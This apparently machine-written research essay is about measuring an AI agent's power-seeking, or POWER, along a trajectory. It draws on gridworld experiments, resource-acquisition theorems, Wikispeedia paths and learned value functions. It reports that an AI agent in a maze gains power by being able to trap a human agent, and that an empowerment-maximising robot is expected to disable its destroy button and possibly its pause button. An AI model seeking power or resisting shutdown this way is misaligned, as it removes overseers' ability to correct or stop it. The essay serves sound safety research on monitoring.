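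*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the paper with the power-seeking theorems, acknowledges the resemblance. It cites turnpike theory as the study of "a similar notion", in which some paths of accumulation are more likely to be optimal than others.

The resemblance is closest in the 1958 growth model. Whatever final mix of capital goods the planners want, over a long horizon they should spend the middle years with the mix that grows fastest. That mix is a way station in Harris's sense. The resemblance is looser in the fishery, because the turnpike there depends on the objective. The plateau moved from 2.75 to 3.64 when the costs changed. A turnpike theorem of this kind shows that one goal leads to similar paths from many starting points, but not that many goals lead through the same state.

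### Taking resources to use them elsewhere

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the danger explicitly. Both researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and they wanted to know whether a powerful agent would leave alone a part of the world it doesn't care about.

The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent has a pool of resources, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it allocates there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones, which the agent can then allocate to any region. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final states of the regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if every final state there has the same value.

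Their first theorem concerns plans that eventually return at least the resources they use, such as building solar panels that generate as much energy as it took to make them. If such a plan is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and it doesn't tie up resources that an optimal strategy needs elsewhere, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The result is weak because another optimal strategy might leave the region alone.

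Under the second theorem, which is stronger, every optimal strategy takes some of the resources if they would allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. The third theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's final state could matter to it.

The Bit Universe, a toy example, also includes the spending. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1, with some regions counting for more than others. In each region it can burn one bit per step, which destroys the bit and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit to flip a bit. If the agent is indifferent to one region, and the others contain at least as many zeros as that region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one. Giving the region some positive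 weight doesn't protect it either, since the agent then sets the region's bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most a single 0.

In the model, agents provably acquire resources, and the Bit Universe illustrates what they use them for. But neither determines the order of events, because utility depends only on the final state. Suppose the unvalued region has four bits, a valued region has four zeros, and the agent starts with no energy. The agent could burn all four bits before spending any energy, so its reserve would go 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Or it could spend each unit one step after getting it, so its reserve would go 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Both strategies are optimal and end in the same state, but only the first produces a clear peak in the reserve.

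The theorems don't require the agent to spend everything either. Surplus resources do no harm in this model, so an optimal agent may collect energy it never uses. Deriving a rise followed by a fall would require adding something to the model that makes timing matter, such as a penalty for delay or equipment the agent must complete before doing anything else.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest thinking of the region as the one where humans live. The agent then does harm because the bits it burns belong to humans, but its energy curve would be exactly the same if no one lived there.

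### From hub to target on Wikipedia

The best evidence about people comes from Wikispeedia, an online game played on a small version of Wikipedia with about 4,000 articles and 120,000 links. A player gets two random articles and tries to click from one to the other in as few steps as possible, seeing only the links on the current page. *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (West and Leskovec, 2012) analysed more than 30,000 completed games from about 9,400 internet addresses. Most pairs of articles were about three clicks apart, and the median player needed four, not counting clicks that the player later undid.

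One player had to get from the article on the dik-dik, a small antelope, to the one on Albert Einstein, and went through water, electrons and quantum mechanics. The article on water was the turning point because its links to many parts of the network let the player move from animals towards physics.

To see whether this was typical, West and Leskovec took games whose shortest solution was three clicks and plotted the average number of outgoing links from the article at each step. Starting articles averaged about 30 links. The average rose to between 80 and 100 after the first click, then declined slowly as players approached the target. With links as a proxy for options, the average follows an accumulate-then-spend curve.

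Other measurements are consistent with this. Compared with the starting article, the hub had more links that led closer to the target, but they were a smaller share of its links. The text of successive articles became steadily more similar to the target's. West and Leskovec also trained a statistical model to distinguish links that players chose from links that nobody chose. A page's number of links mattered most at the start, but from the second or third click its similarity to the target mattered more. This switch came earlier in more efficient games.

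Going to a hub first makes sense for someone who doesn't know how all the pages are linked. *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (2025) describes the strategy as a way of managing uncertainty, since a well-connected page raises the chance of finding a route to the right neighbourhood. This resembles Kosoy's suggestion that power helps agents whose model of the world is inaccurate.

But this rise and fall can happen without uncertainty. West and Leskovec also ran a program that knew the whole network and always took a shortest route. The average number of links on the pages it visited also rose with the first click, though its hubs had about 20 fewer links than those of players who found an equally short route. They call this rise purely statistical, because pages that lie on many shortest routes tend to have many links. The game's design also partly explains the later fall. The game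 chooses its targets at random, and the average article has only 26 links, so a player who has reached a hub usually has to end on a page with fewer links.

A comparison with random paths supports the same conclusion. Bertics, Chrastil and Carlson (2026), in *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network*, compared 70,770 human paths through Wikispeedia with paths of the same length from the same starting articles, generated by programs that chose links at random. The number of visits to an article was correlated with its number of links at 0.71 for people and 0.79 for a program that chose among links with equal probability. Spending time on well-connected pages is therefore not evidence of a goal. However, the visit counts cover whole paths, so they don't show how often a random path rises and then falls.

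People's paths stayed together longer than the programs' paths did. When Bertics and colleagues sampled 15 paths leaving the same article, the human paths split into about 5.5 branches at each fork on average, compared with 7.0 for the equal-probability program. The number of links on the article explained 51–71% of the variation in branching for the random programs but only 24–36% for people. Players seem to share some knowledge of which routes are useful, even though they never communicate, and the number of links on a page doesn't capture that knowledge.

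*Navigating Knowledge* (Piccardi and West, 2025) reviews studies of ordinary Wikipedia readers, who have no target. Those who follow links tend to start on general, popular pages and move to narrower ones. The average centrality of their pages is low and declines during a session, with no initial climb. This suggests that having a distant target produces the climb, but players and readers also start in different places. Players begin on a random article, whereas most readers arrive from a search engine, often on a page close to what they want.

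The Wikispeedia curves also don't settle Harris's question about individual runs. An average can rise from 30 to 90 links even if many players never visit a hub, because a few articles have nearly 300 links. *Milgram's experiment in the knowledge space* (2024) notes that players sometimes choose links at random, especially early in the game, so individual paths are probably more irregular than the averages. West and Leskovec's curves exclude the 54% of games that players abandoned. Piccardi and West report that players who give up also move quickly to a hub and then drift away from the target, so the rise is not a sign of success.

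### The same curve for different purposes

The rule that the saver should eat 1/n of the stock of grain also holds for anyone whose resources grow at a fixed rate, who has to use them by a known date, and whose satisfaction is the logarithm of what they spend each period. A parent paying for a child's education and a criminal financing a series of robberies could therefore have the same ten account balances. An investigator would have to look at what the money bought to tell them apart.

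The shape is at most a sign of planning towards a deadline or endpoint, and it can occur without any planning, as it did in the one-way corridor. Ordinary projects have deadlines and endpoints too, so a monitor that treated the shape as a warning would raise many false alarms.

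## Maze experiments that compute POWER exactly

The hypothesis grew out of experiments with small mazes, where a computer can calculate the POWER of every position. The mazes are gridworlds made of square cells. Each cell the agent can occupy is a state, and on each turn the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. Harris published maps of POWER for a single agent. Harris and Simon Suo (screen name simonsdsuo) then added a second agent in *Instrumental convergence* (2022). Later that month, Gladstone AI released the code as POWERplay, a free Python toolkit.

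### From reward functions to a map

The program makes a map in four steps.

1. Draw a reward function by giving every cell an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Find the optimal value of every cell by value iteration. The program starts with a guess, such as zero everywhere. It then sweeps through the maze repeatedly, replacing each cell's value with the cell's own reward plus γ times the highest current value among the cells the agent could be in next.
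3. Subtract the cell's own reward and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, as the definition of POWER requires.
4. Repeat this for many reward functions and average the results for each cell.

The second step uses the Bellman equation as an update rule. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so a far-sighted agent takes longer to solve. At γ = 0.99, about 760 sweeps reduce an error of 1 on the POWER scale to 0.0005. More sweeps can make the solution for each goal as exact as the analyst likes, but the average over goals is still an estimate because the program can only try a finite number of them.

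### Junctions and centres

On a 3×3 grid, POWER is highest in the centre and lowest in the corners. An agent in a corner may need four steps to reach the cell with the highest reward, while an agent in the centre needs at most two.

The main example is a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells. For a very short-sighted agent, with γ = 0.01, Harris found three levels of POWER: lowest at dead ends, higher in corridors and highest at junctions. Such an agent's POWER depends almost entirely on its next reward, so it is roughly the average of the best reward within one step. At a dead end the agent can stay or leave, and the better of two uniform rewards averages 2/3. In a corridor it has three options and a POWER of about 3/4. At a junction of three corridors it has four options and a POWER of about 4/5.

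For a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the whole maze. Harris compares two junctions with equally good local options. The bottom right of the maze is at least ten steps from the first junction, while every cell is within seven steps of the second. The short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but the far-sighted agent has more at the second. The same pattern appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells, where POWER depended mostly on local features at γ = 0.1 and on long distances at γ = 0.99.

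POWER also rises everywhere as γ increases, so a value from one map can't be compared with a value from the other.

### The profile these maps predict

Nobody traced a route on these maps, but it is easy to predict how POWER would change along one from one dead end to another. On the short-sighted map, POWER along a route through two junctions might go 0.67, 0.75, 0.80, 0.75, 0.80, 0.75, 0.67. This has the accumulate-then-spend shape under the looser definition given earlier, but not under the stricter one, because POWER dips between the junctions.

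A short-sighted agent would rarely make this journey, though. It moves only if a neighbouring cell is better than its own, and in a corridor its own cell is the best of the three within reach a third of the time. The bumpy curve would mostly come from plotting a far-sighted agent's journey using POWER values computed for a short-sighted agent.

The far-sighted profile is smoother, and in a maze without loops it can be derived. As γ approaches 1, the agent always walks to the cell with the highest reward and stays there. The best of 31 uniform rewards averages about 0.97, and the other 30 average half of that. The agent therefore loses about 0.48 for each cell it has to pass through on the way. This gives

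POWER ≈ 0.97 − (1 − γ) · 0.48 · (average number of cells to pass through)

where the average is over all the places the best cell could be. For a very patient agent, POWER is thus a measure of how close a cell is to all the others.

In a maze without loops, each step along a direct route brings the agent closer to every cell ahead of it and further from every cell behind it. POWER therefore rises while more than half of the maze lies ahead, and falls after that. A direct route between two dead ends starts with the rest of the maze ahead of the agent and ends with it behind, so POWER rises to a single peak and then falls, whatever the agent's goal is.

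Suppose three corridors of ten cells each meet at a central cell, again making 31 cells. At γ = 0.999, POWER rises from about 0.964 at one dead end to 0.967 at the centre, then falls back to 0.964 at another dead end. The fall is tiny because the agent could still leave its favourite cell at any time.

If the starting cell and the best cell are both random, the agent passes through the centre only when they lie in different corridors. Within one corridor, POWER only rises or only falls along the journey. With a margin of a tenth of the range of POWER, the rise and fall appears in 51% of runs, barely a majority.

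### The test that nobody seems to have run

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published the plot that Harris proposed. The experiment isn't difficult. Gladstone AI expected that a graduate student with some Python experience could reproduce its earlier results within an hour and have new ones within a week.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest later work, but it uses a different measure. It studies an AI assistant that shares a 5×5 grid with the user it serves and a bystander. At every step of a run, Yang and colleagues estimated effective empowerment, which is the information that a person's actions carry about later states, here three steps ahead. They then added up the estimates, giving later steps less weight, and compared the total with the total for an assistant that acted at random. The separate estimates could show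 whether empowerment rose and then fell, which a total can't show.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, treats POWERplay as evidence about power-seeking and lists gridworlds among the settings in which power-seeking has been "proven or measured". That claim is too strong if it refers to behaviour. The maps measure how useful each position would be to an agent with a random goal, not which positions an agent with a particular goal visits.

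A proper test would use one sample of reward functions to map POWER and a few thousand new ones as the goals of the agents it follows. Each agent would start in a random cell and run until it settled. The test would compare each agent with the random walker suggested earlier and with a second walker that takes a direct route of the same length, from the same starting cell, to a cell chosen without regard to its reward.

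The random walker is a weak comparison by itself. In a long corridor it is typically only about ten cells from its start after 100 steps, so it may never get near the centre. Agents might show the rise and fall of POWER more often simply because they travel farther.

The direct route controls for this, and in an ordinary maze it would probably remove most of the effect. When rewards are independent and uniform, the best cell is equally likely to be anywhere, so a far-sighted agent takes almost a direct route to a random cell. The agent may detour to collect better rewards or stop at a good cell nearby, but neither gives it a reason to seek out cells with high POWER.

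The peak has a geometric cause. A straight line between two points on the edge of a circle passes closer to the centre than either endpoint is, and routes between outlying parts of a maze usually do something similar.

The experiment would be more informative in a world where an agent can prepare before heading for its goal. For example, a maze could have a key that opens several rooms, and the agent might not know which one contains its reward. The test would then be whether agents that take detours raise their POWER more often than travellers following a direct route. POWERplay lets users design their own worlds, so this too could be tried at small scale.

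### Way stations and POWER

Lying on many routes and having high POWER are different properties. Network scientists call the first betweenness. For very patient agents in a maze without loops, POWER corresponds to closeness, which is a short average distance to everywhere else. Harris wrote that being a way station for many maximisers "is what high POWER means", but that describes betweenness.

POWER and betweenness can rank cells of the three-corridor maze differently. An alcove off the central cell has zero betweenness because no route between two other cells passes through it. But it is one step from the centre, and a very patient agent has more POWER there than three cells down a corridor, where many routes pass.

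A position can also lie on many routes and still have low POWER. Suppose a narrow corridor is the only connection between two large rooms. Every journey from one room to the other uses the corridor, but a short-sighted agent has a POWER of only about 3/4 there, compared with about 5/6 in the middle of a room, where it has five options. On the short-sighted map, POWER would therefore fall and then rise during a journey between the rooms, the reverse of the predicted shape, even though the agent passed through an obvious way station.

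The test should record both properties for every cell. Otherwise an analyst could find that most journeys pass through way stations, which is nearly true by definition, and mistake this for evidence that agents accumulate POWER.

### How many goals to sample

Power changes little from one step to the next in a far-sighted profile. At γ = 0.99, the bound derived earlier limits the expected rise from one step to 0.005. Sampling noise could easily hide a difference this small or create a false peak.

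Suppose the scores for different goals have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is about right for a short-sighted agent in a corridor. If the analyst estimates the POWER of two cells from separate samples of N reward functions each, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of

0.2 · √(2/N)

For a difference of 0.005 to equal two standard errors, √(2/N) must be 0.0125, so N must be 12,800. A difference half as large would require an N four times as large.

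Using the same reward functions for both cells greatly reduces the number needed. A reward function with unusually high rewards raises both cells' scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the shared variation. For neighbouring cells at γ = 0.99, the two scores can't differ by more than 0.01 for any single reward function, because the agent can step back. The standard deviation of their difference is therefore at most 0.01, and 16 reward functions are enough to detect a difference of 0.005 at two standard errors. Detecting a difference of 0.001 would take at most 400.

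Value iteration solves a goal for the whole maze at once, so reusing the same reward functions for every cell takes no extra computation. The errors at neighbouring cells will then be correlated, which helps when comparing cells but makes the usual separate error bars for each cell misleading about the curve. Error bars on the rise and the fall would be better.

A larger world takes more computation mainly because it has more states. Adding a second agent to the 31-cell maze increases the number of states from 31 to 961, because each state has to specify both agents' positions. With five agents, there would be more than 28 million states.

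### Two agents in one maze

Harris and simonsdsuo called their two agents Agent H, for a human, and Agent A, for a powerful AI. They assumed the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human's policy barely changes while the AI learns. For each sampled goal, Agent H first learns its best policy while Agent A moves at random. The program then freezes this policy, and Agent A learns the best response to it for a goal of its own.

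Agent A's POWER is its average score when it plays this best response. Agent H's POWER is the average score of its frozen policy once Agent A is pursuing goals too. That policy is no longer optimal, because Agent H, the human, did not prepare for Agent A to pursue goals.

The agents' goals in this experiment were statistically unrelated, and at first the agents could pass through each other. With γ = 0.1 for both, and Agent H in the same cell both times, Agent H had a POWER of 0.680 when Agent A was in a corridor and 0.653 when Agent A was at a junction. Over all 961 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated.

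This result depends on an unusual feature of the rewards. The program draws a separate reward for each pair of positions, so when Agent A moves one cell, Agent H faces a completely new set of rewards. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and they could still pass through each other, neither would affect the other and the correlation would be zero. The −0.54 is therefore evidence about agents whose goals concern the whole state of the world, including where the other agent is, and not about how much any two agents with unrelated goals usually conflict.

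Harris and simonsdsuo then barred the agents from sharing a cell, which left 930 states. The effect on the correlation depended on how far ahead the agents looked.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents both lose POWER when they stand next to each other and get in each other's way, so they share an interest in keeping apart and their conflict becomes milder. The conflict between far-sighted agents becomes worse, because Agent A can now trap Agent H in a dead-end corridor at the top right of the maze.

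Agent A's POWER was highest when Agent H was in one of two cells in that corridor and Agent A was two steps from being able to block the exit. Agent H's POWER was much lower in those two cells. The effect appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. Harris and simonsdsuo described this abrupt onset as anecdotal, and said their conclusions in general were based on examples rather than a systematic study.

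To block the corridor, Agent A has to stand at its mouth and give up its freedom of movement. On average over its goals, it would rather keep its options open, so it values being able to block the corridor rather than actually blocking it. Harris mentioned this in reply to a reader's question about bargaining. The reader had imagined a car buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, although both sides would accept any price up to $10,000. The buyer has fewer options after the commitment but will probably get a better deal.

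This complicates the idea of spending power. If Agent A walked to the mouth of the corridor and stayed there, its own POWER would fall, and an observer who saw only that curve might think the agent was settling down to its goal. The observer could tell what had happened by also looking at Agent H's POWER.

Blocking of this kind also emerges in trained systems. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant and trained the assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Depending on the type and the training, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run, although its training did not reward it for hindering the bystander.

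The 96% came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. Assistants with the same abilities that maximised the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in only 27% of layouts. The layouts were also the same, so the difference came from the assistant's objective.

### Measuring the humans' power instead

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making human power the objective of an AI system. Their robot doesn't try to guess what a person wants. It estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each of many possible goals, and calculates

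power = log₂ (sum of the squared probabilities)

Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits of power. If reaching each cell of the 31-cell maze counts as a goal, a person who can reach every cell has about 5 bits, and a person trapped in a two-cell corridor has 1 bit. Squaring the probability of achieving each goal gives more weight to reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes therefore gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 0 bits.

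This measure uses the robot's model of human behaviour, which includes habits, mistakes and social norms, whereas POWER assumes that people play perfectly. By this measure, a person offered thousands of buttons may have less power than a person offered ten, because they are more likely to press the wrong one.

With several people, the formula gives extra weight to those with little power. If one person loses their last choice between two options, giving more to someone who already has at least that much choice can't make up for it. The formula also favours an even spread over time. If the robot weighs today and tomorrow equally, it prefers one person having 1 bit and the other 2 bits today, then swapping tomorrow, to both having 1 bit today and 2 bits tomorrow. So it has a reason to avoid large swings in human power as well as low levels of it.

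Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Moving away matters because a robot standing in the doorway would have been another case of corridor blocking.

The experiment had only one human, so it did not test how the robot would balance the interests of several. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also significantly reduced the user's reward.

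A robot that seeks power for humans may also gain power for itself. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. They also expect that the robot would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but might disable that too if it considered its help important enough. Whether this is acceptable depends heavily on how accurately the robot estimates its usefulness.

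A second paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives a revised version of the measure from explicit principles. Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot would disable the destroy button under most settings of a simple model, and they leave large-scale estimation and experiments to a later paper. The exact calculation works backwards from the final states of the world, so the program must be able to list every state of the world, as it can in a maze.

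## Learned value functions for worlds too large to enumerate

Calculating POWER exactly requires listing every state and finding a solution for every sampled goal, which is infeasible in most worlds larger than a maze. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, researchers usually train a neural network to predict values and use its predictions even for states that were not in its training data. A power profile requires predictions only for the states that one run visits, but for many different goals.

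### A single random goal in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used learned values to track changes in an agent's abilities. The tests took place in SafeLife, a grid game with billions of states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. SafeLife adds an agent that can walk around and create or destroy cells. In one task, the agent earns rewards for making grey patterns in marked areas. Damage to green patterns elsewhere does not affect the reward, so an agent trained on the reward alone often destroys them.

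To prevent this, they used attainable utility preservation, which penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue some other, auxiliary goal. With N auxiliary goals, the reward for action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, doing nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the value, under auxiliary goal i, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking equipment in a factory, for example, would make many goals harder to achieve, including ones the designers forgot to specify.

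An earlier version of the method gave every state of a tiny gridworld a random reward. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, noted that such methods needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. Turner and colleagues instead generated the auxiliary goal from images of the game:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program saved images.
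2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, learned to reduce each image to a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, whatever feature of the game it happened to track.
3. Another network spent a million steps learning Q for this reward.
4. The program froze that network and trained the agent on the real task, with the penalty, for 3.9 million steps.

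They used only one auxiliary goal. They compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty on four tasks, usually using four sets of eight random levels. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
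| Make grey patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Same, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Same, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, sometimes prevented more damage, but agents trained with it consistently earned less reward. It penalises moving a crate as heavily as wedging it permanently into a corner, whereas attainable utility preservation only lightly penalises changes that the agent can easily undo.

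Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that values under different goals are heavily correlated, because destroying things makes most goals harder. If so, a single learned value might roughly track POWER. But results were worse with four or eight auxiliary goals, although extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain why. A larger sample of goals should improve an estimate of average ability, so the penalty may have worked partly for some other reason. They suggest that the penalty may also have helped the agent learn the main task.

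The penalty also differs from a change in POWER. Suppose an action raises the value of one goal by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3. The average value stays the same, but the penalty is 0.3λ because the formula averages the absolute changes. A power profile would have to keep the signs and compare each state with the one before it, rather than with the result of doing nothing.

This study is now mostly of historical interest. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the learned values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the original method protects the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people affected. This is one reason Heitzig and Potham measure human power instead.

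### One model for many goals

At a million steps per goal, as in SafeLife, training a separate network for each of a thousand goals would take a billion steps. It takes less compute to learn where the agent's behaviour leads, which does not depend on any reward, and add the rewards afterwards.

Successor features are a simple way to do this. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes them as predictions of how much of each feature an agent will accumulate under a given policy. For example, a courier's route might lead to a discounted total of 12 parcels delivered and 5 litres of fuel burned. If a parcel is worth 1 and a litre of fuel costs 0.5, the route is worth 9.5. If the price of fuel doubles, we can calculate the route's new value, 7, without retraining. But we can't tell from this route's totals whether a different route would now be better.

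Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, address this with forward-backward representations. Their model learns the features as well as a whole family of policies. For rewards that depend only on the state, it has three parts, each a list of d numbers:

- z stands for a goal, and for the policy that pursues it.
- B(s′) describes state s′ as a destination.
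- F(s, a, z) describes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then pursues z.

Write FᵀB for the result of multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up. Training adjusts F and B until F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) · ρ(s′) matches the expected discounted number of visits to s′, where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′. No rewards are involved so far. When someone specifies a reward function r, the program computes z as the average of r(s′) · B(s′) over the training data. Multiplying visits by rewards and adding up then gives

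Σ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) · ρ(s′) · r(s′) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz

This is the value of taking action a and then following the policy for z. That policy always chooses the action with the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀz, so no single change of action could improve it. Such a policy is optimal by the Bellman equation, so Q*(s, a) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz.

The earlier example with three exits illustrates the formula. Exits A, B and C have rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. Let the start state have a reward of 0.5 and let γ = 0.9. An exact model can use one entry per state, with the model's B scaled so that z is the list of rewards, (0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.6). For going to exit B, F is the list of expected visits, (1, 0, 9, 0). The value is 0.5 + 9 · 0.9 = 8.6, compared with 2.3 for exit A and 5.9 for exit C. Subtracting the start state's reward from 8.6 and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ = 1/9 gives 0.9, as before.

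An analyst could estimate POWER along a trajectory by following the maze program's procedure without value iteration. For each sampled reward function, the analyst would compute z and use the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀz over the actions a as the optimal value of each state s on the trajectory. With 1,000 reward functions, 500 states and five actions, this takes 2.5 million evaluations of F and no further training. This is only a proposal. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of POWER that uses forward-backward representations or successor features.

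### From mazes to humanoid robots

Touati and Ollivier tested their models on mazes, a simulated robot arm and a version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. More recent models control real robots. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one in thousands of parallel simulations and ran it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. An operator can give the model a reward function, a target pose or a recorded movement, and it acts on this without further training. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a depth camera so that the same robot could adapt to uneven ground. Training took 192 million steps, or about ten hours on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips.

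The limited range of goals is probably a bigger obstacle to measuring POWER this way than the amount of computation. B in BFM-Zero receives only the state of the robot's own body, so it can't express a reward for moving a cube or opening a door, as *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) notes. By this measure, a robot would probably gain POWER by getting up off the floor, but it would gain none merely by picking up a key. *I-BFM* (2026) extends the approach to the positions of objects and the robot's contact with them.

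The procedure also needs two small changes for these robots. Their actions are continuous, so the analyst can't compare every action and has to use the one the trained policy recommends. The model in P-BFM counts visits from the next step onwards, so its values already leave out the current reward, and the analyst should skip the subtraction and multiply by 1 − γ.

### Blurred goals and unstable training

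A list of d numbers can't describe every possible goal. Touati and Ollivier's model treats any reward uncorrelated with B as if it were zero. In one of their mazes, a model with d = 25 blurred the goals so much that the agent often stopped right next to its target.

This is a serious problem for the goals used in the maze experiments, where every state had its own independent reward. If a world has n equally common states, a model with d independent features keeps only about d/n of the variance in such rewards. With a million states and d = 100, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks from 0.29 to about 0.003. Every state then looks almost equally good, so the power profile is flat wherever the agent goes. An analyst would have to use smoother goals, such as reaching a general area, or goals that depend on only a few features of the state.

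The theoretical guarantee is also weak at the precision a power profile requires. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the total error in the predicted visits is at most ε, and rewards are at most 1, the model's policy comes within 3ε/(1 − γ) of the best possible total. At γ = 0.99, where discounted visits total 100, this bound rules out a false rise of 0.005 in POWER only if ε is below about 0.0008. Errors at neighbouring states may largely cancel, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

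Training may not converge to the right answer. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that when d is smaller than the number of state-action pairs, the error in the optimal value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. They also trained a forward-backward model on a world with only three states, and it had not converged after 100,000 steps. Convergence is difficult because F and the policies depend on each other.

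They solve this by learning the visits for one fixed policy, the one that produced the training data, and then letting the agent improve on it by one step. This version converged and performed 24% better on average on new tasks across ten benchmark domains. But it can give POWER the wrong shape. In the hub tree from earlier, suppose the training data come from an agent that chooses its exits at random. For a very patient agent, true POWER falls from 0.80 at the start to 0.75 at the hub and 0.50 at the end.

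The one-step model is easier to train, but it assumes a random choice at the hub. At the start, it therefore compares the reward of A with the average reward of the three states beyond the hub, and its estimate of 0.64 is too low. Its estimates for the hub and the end are correct, so the profile is 0.64, 0.75, 0.50, and the initial rise falsely indicates accumulation.

### How an uneven error creates a peak

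Another bias comes from choosing the best action. Suppose five actions are equally good, and the network's errors in estimating their values are independent, each with a standard deviation of σ. The highest of the five estimates will be too high by 1.16σ on average, or by 0.56σ if there are only two actions. Averaging over more goals doesn't remove this bias, because it is upward for every goal. It may also build up during training, since the network learns partly from its own estimates for the next state.

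The bias is likely to be larger where the network has seen less data, so it could change the shape of the curve, whereas a uniform bias would only shift the whole curve. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) found that existing methods overestimated the value of actions missing from their training data.

Suppose an agent crosses a little-explored region on its way to an absorbing state, and its true POWER falls at every step. Under each sampled goal, five actions tie for best, and the agent's next move need not be one of them. Suppose also that the error in each estimate, measured on the POWER scale, has a standard deviation of 0.6 divided by the square root of the number of visits in the training data.

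| Step | Visits in training data | True POWER | Upward bias | Estimated POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.007 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.695 | 0.014 | 0.709 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.690 | 0.035 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.680 | 0.070 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.600 | 0.035 | 0.635 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0.507 |

The estimate rises by 0.043 and then falls by 0.243. If POWER in this world ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, the margin set earlier is 0.02, so the false profile passes the test. It also passes the stricter version, because it never dips before the peak. Error bars that reflected only the number of sampled goals would not reveal the problem, because with enough goals they would be tiny.

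One remedy is to train two networks on separate data, use one to choose the best action, and use the other to estimate that action's value. This removes the bias in this example because the second network's errors are unrelated to the choice, but it does not remove any errors that the two networks share.

The 2023 paper found that training methods that deliberately keep values low in unfamiliar states also help agents perform better. But these methods carry the opposite risk for measurement, because a network trained this way could hide a real rise in power when an agent gains it by entering unfamiliar states.

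### Which goals to draw

The choice of goals is part of the measurement, but it may matter less for choosing features. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) considered three families of goals: reaching one random state, random rewards everywhere, and a few rewards scattered at random. The best features were the same for all three, at least for policies that stay close to a reference policy. These features capture rewards that vary slowly over long distances when γ is near 1, and rewards that vary from one state to the next when γ is near 0. A model built for far-sighted goals is therefore poorly suited to measuring short-sighted POWER.

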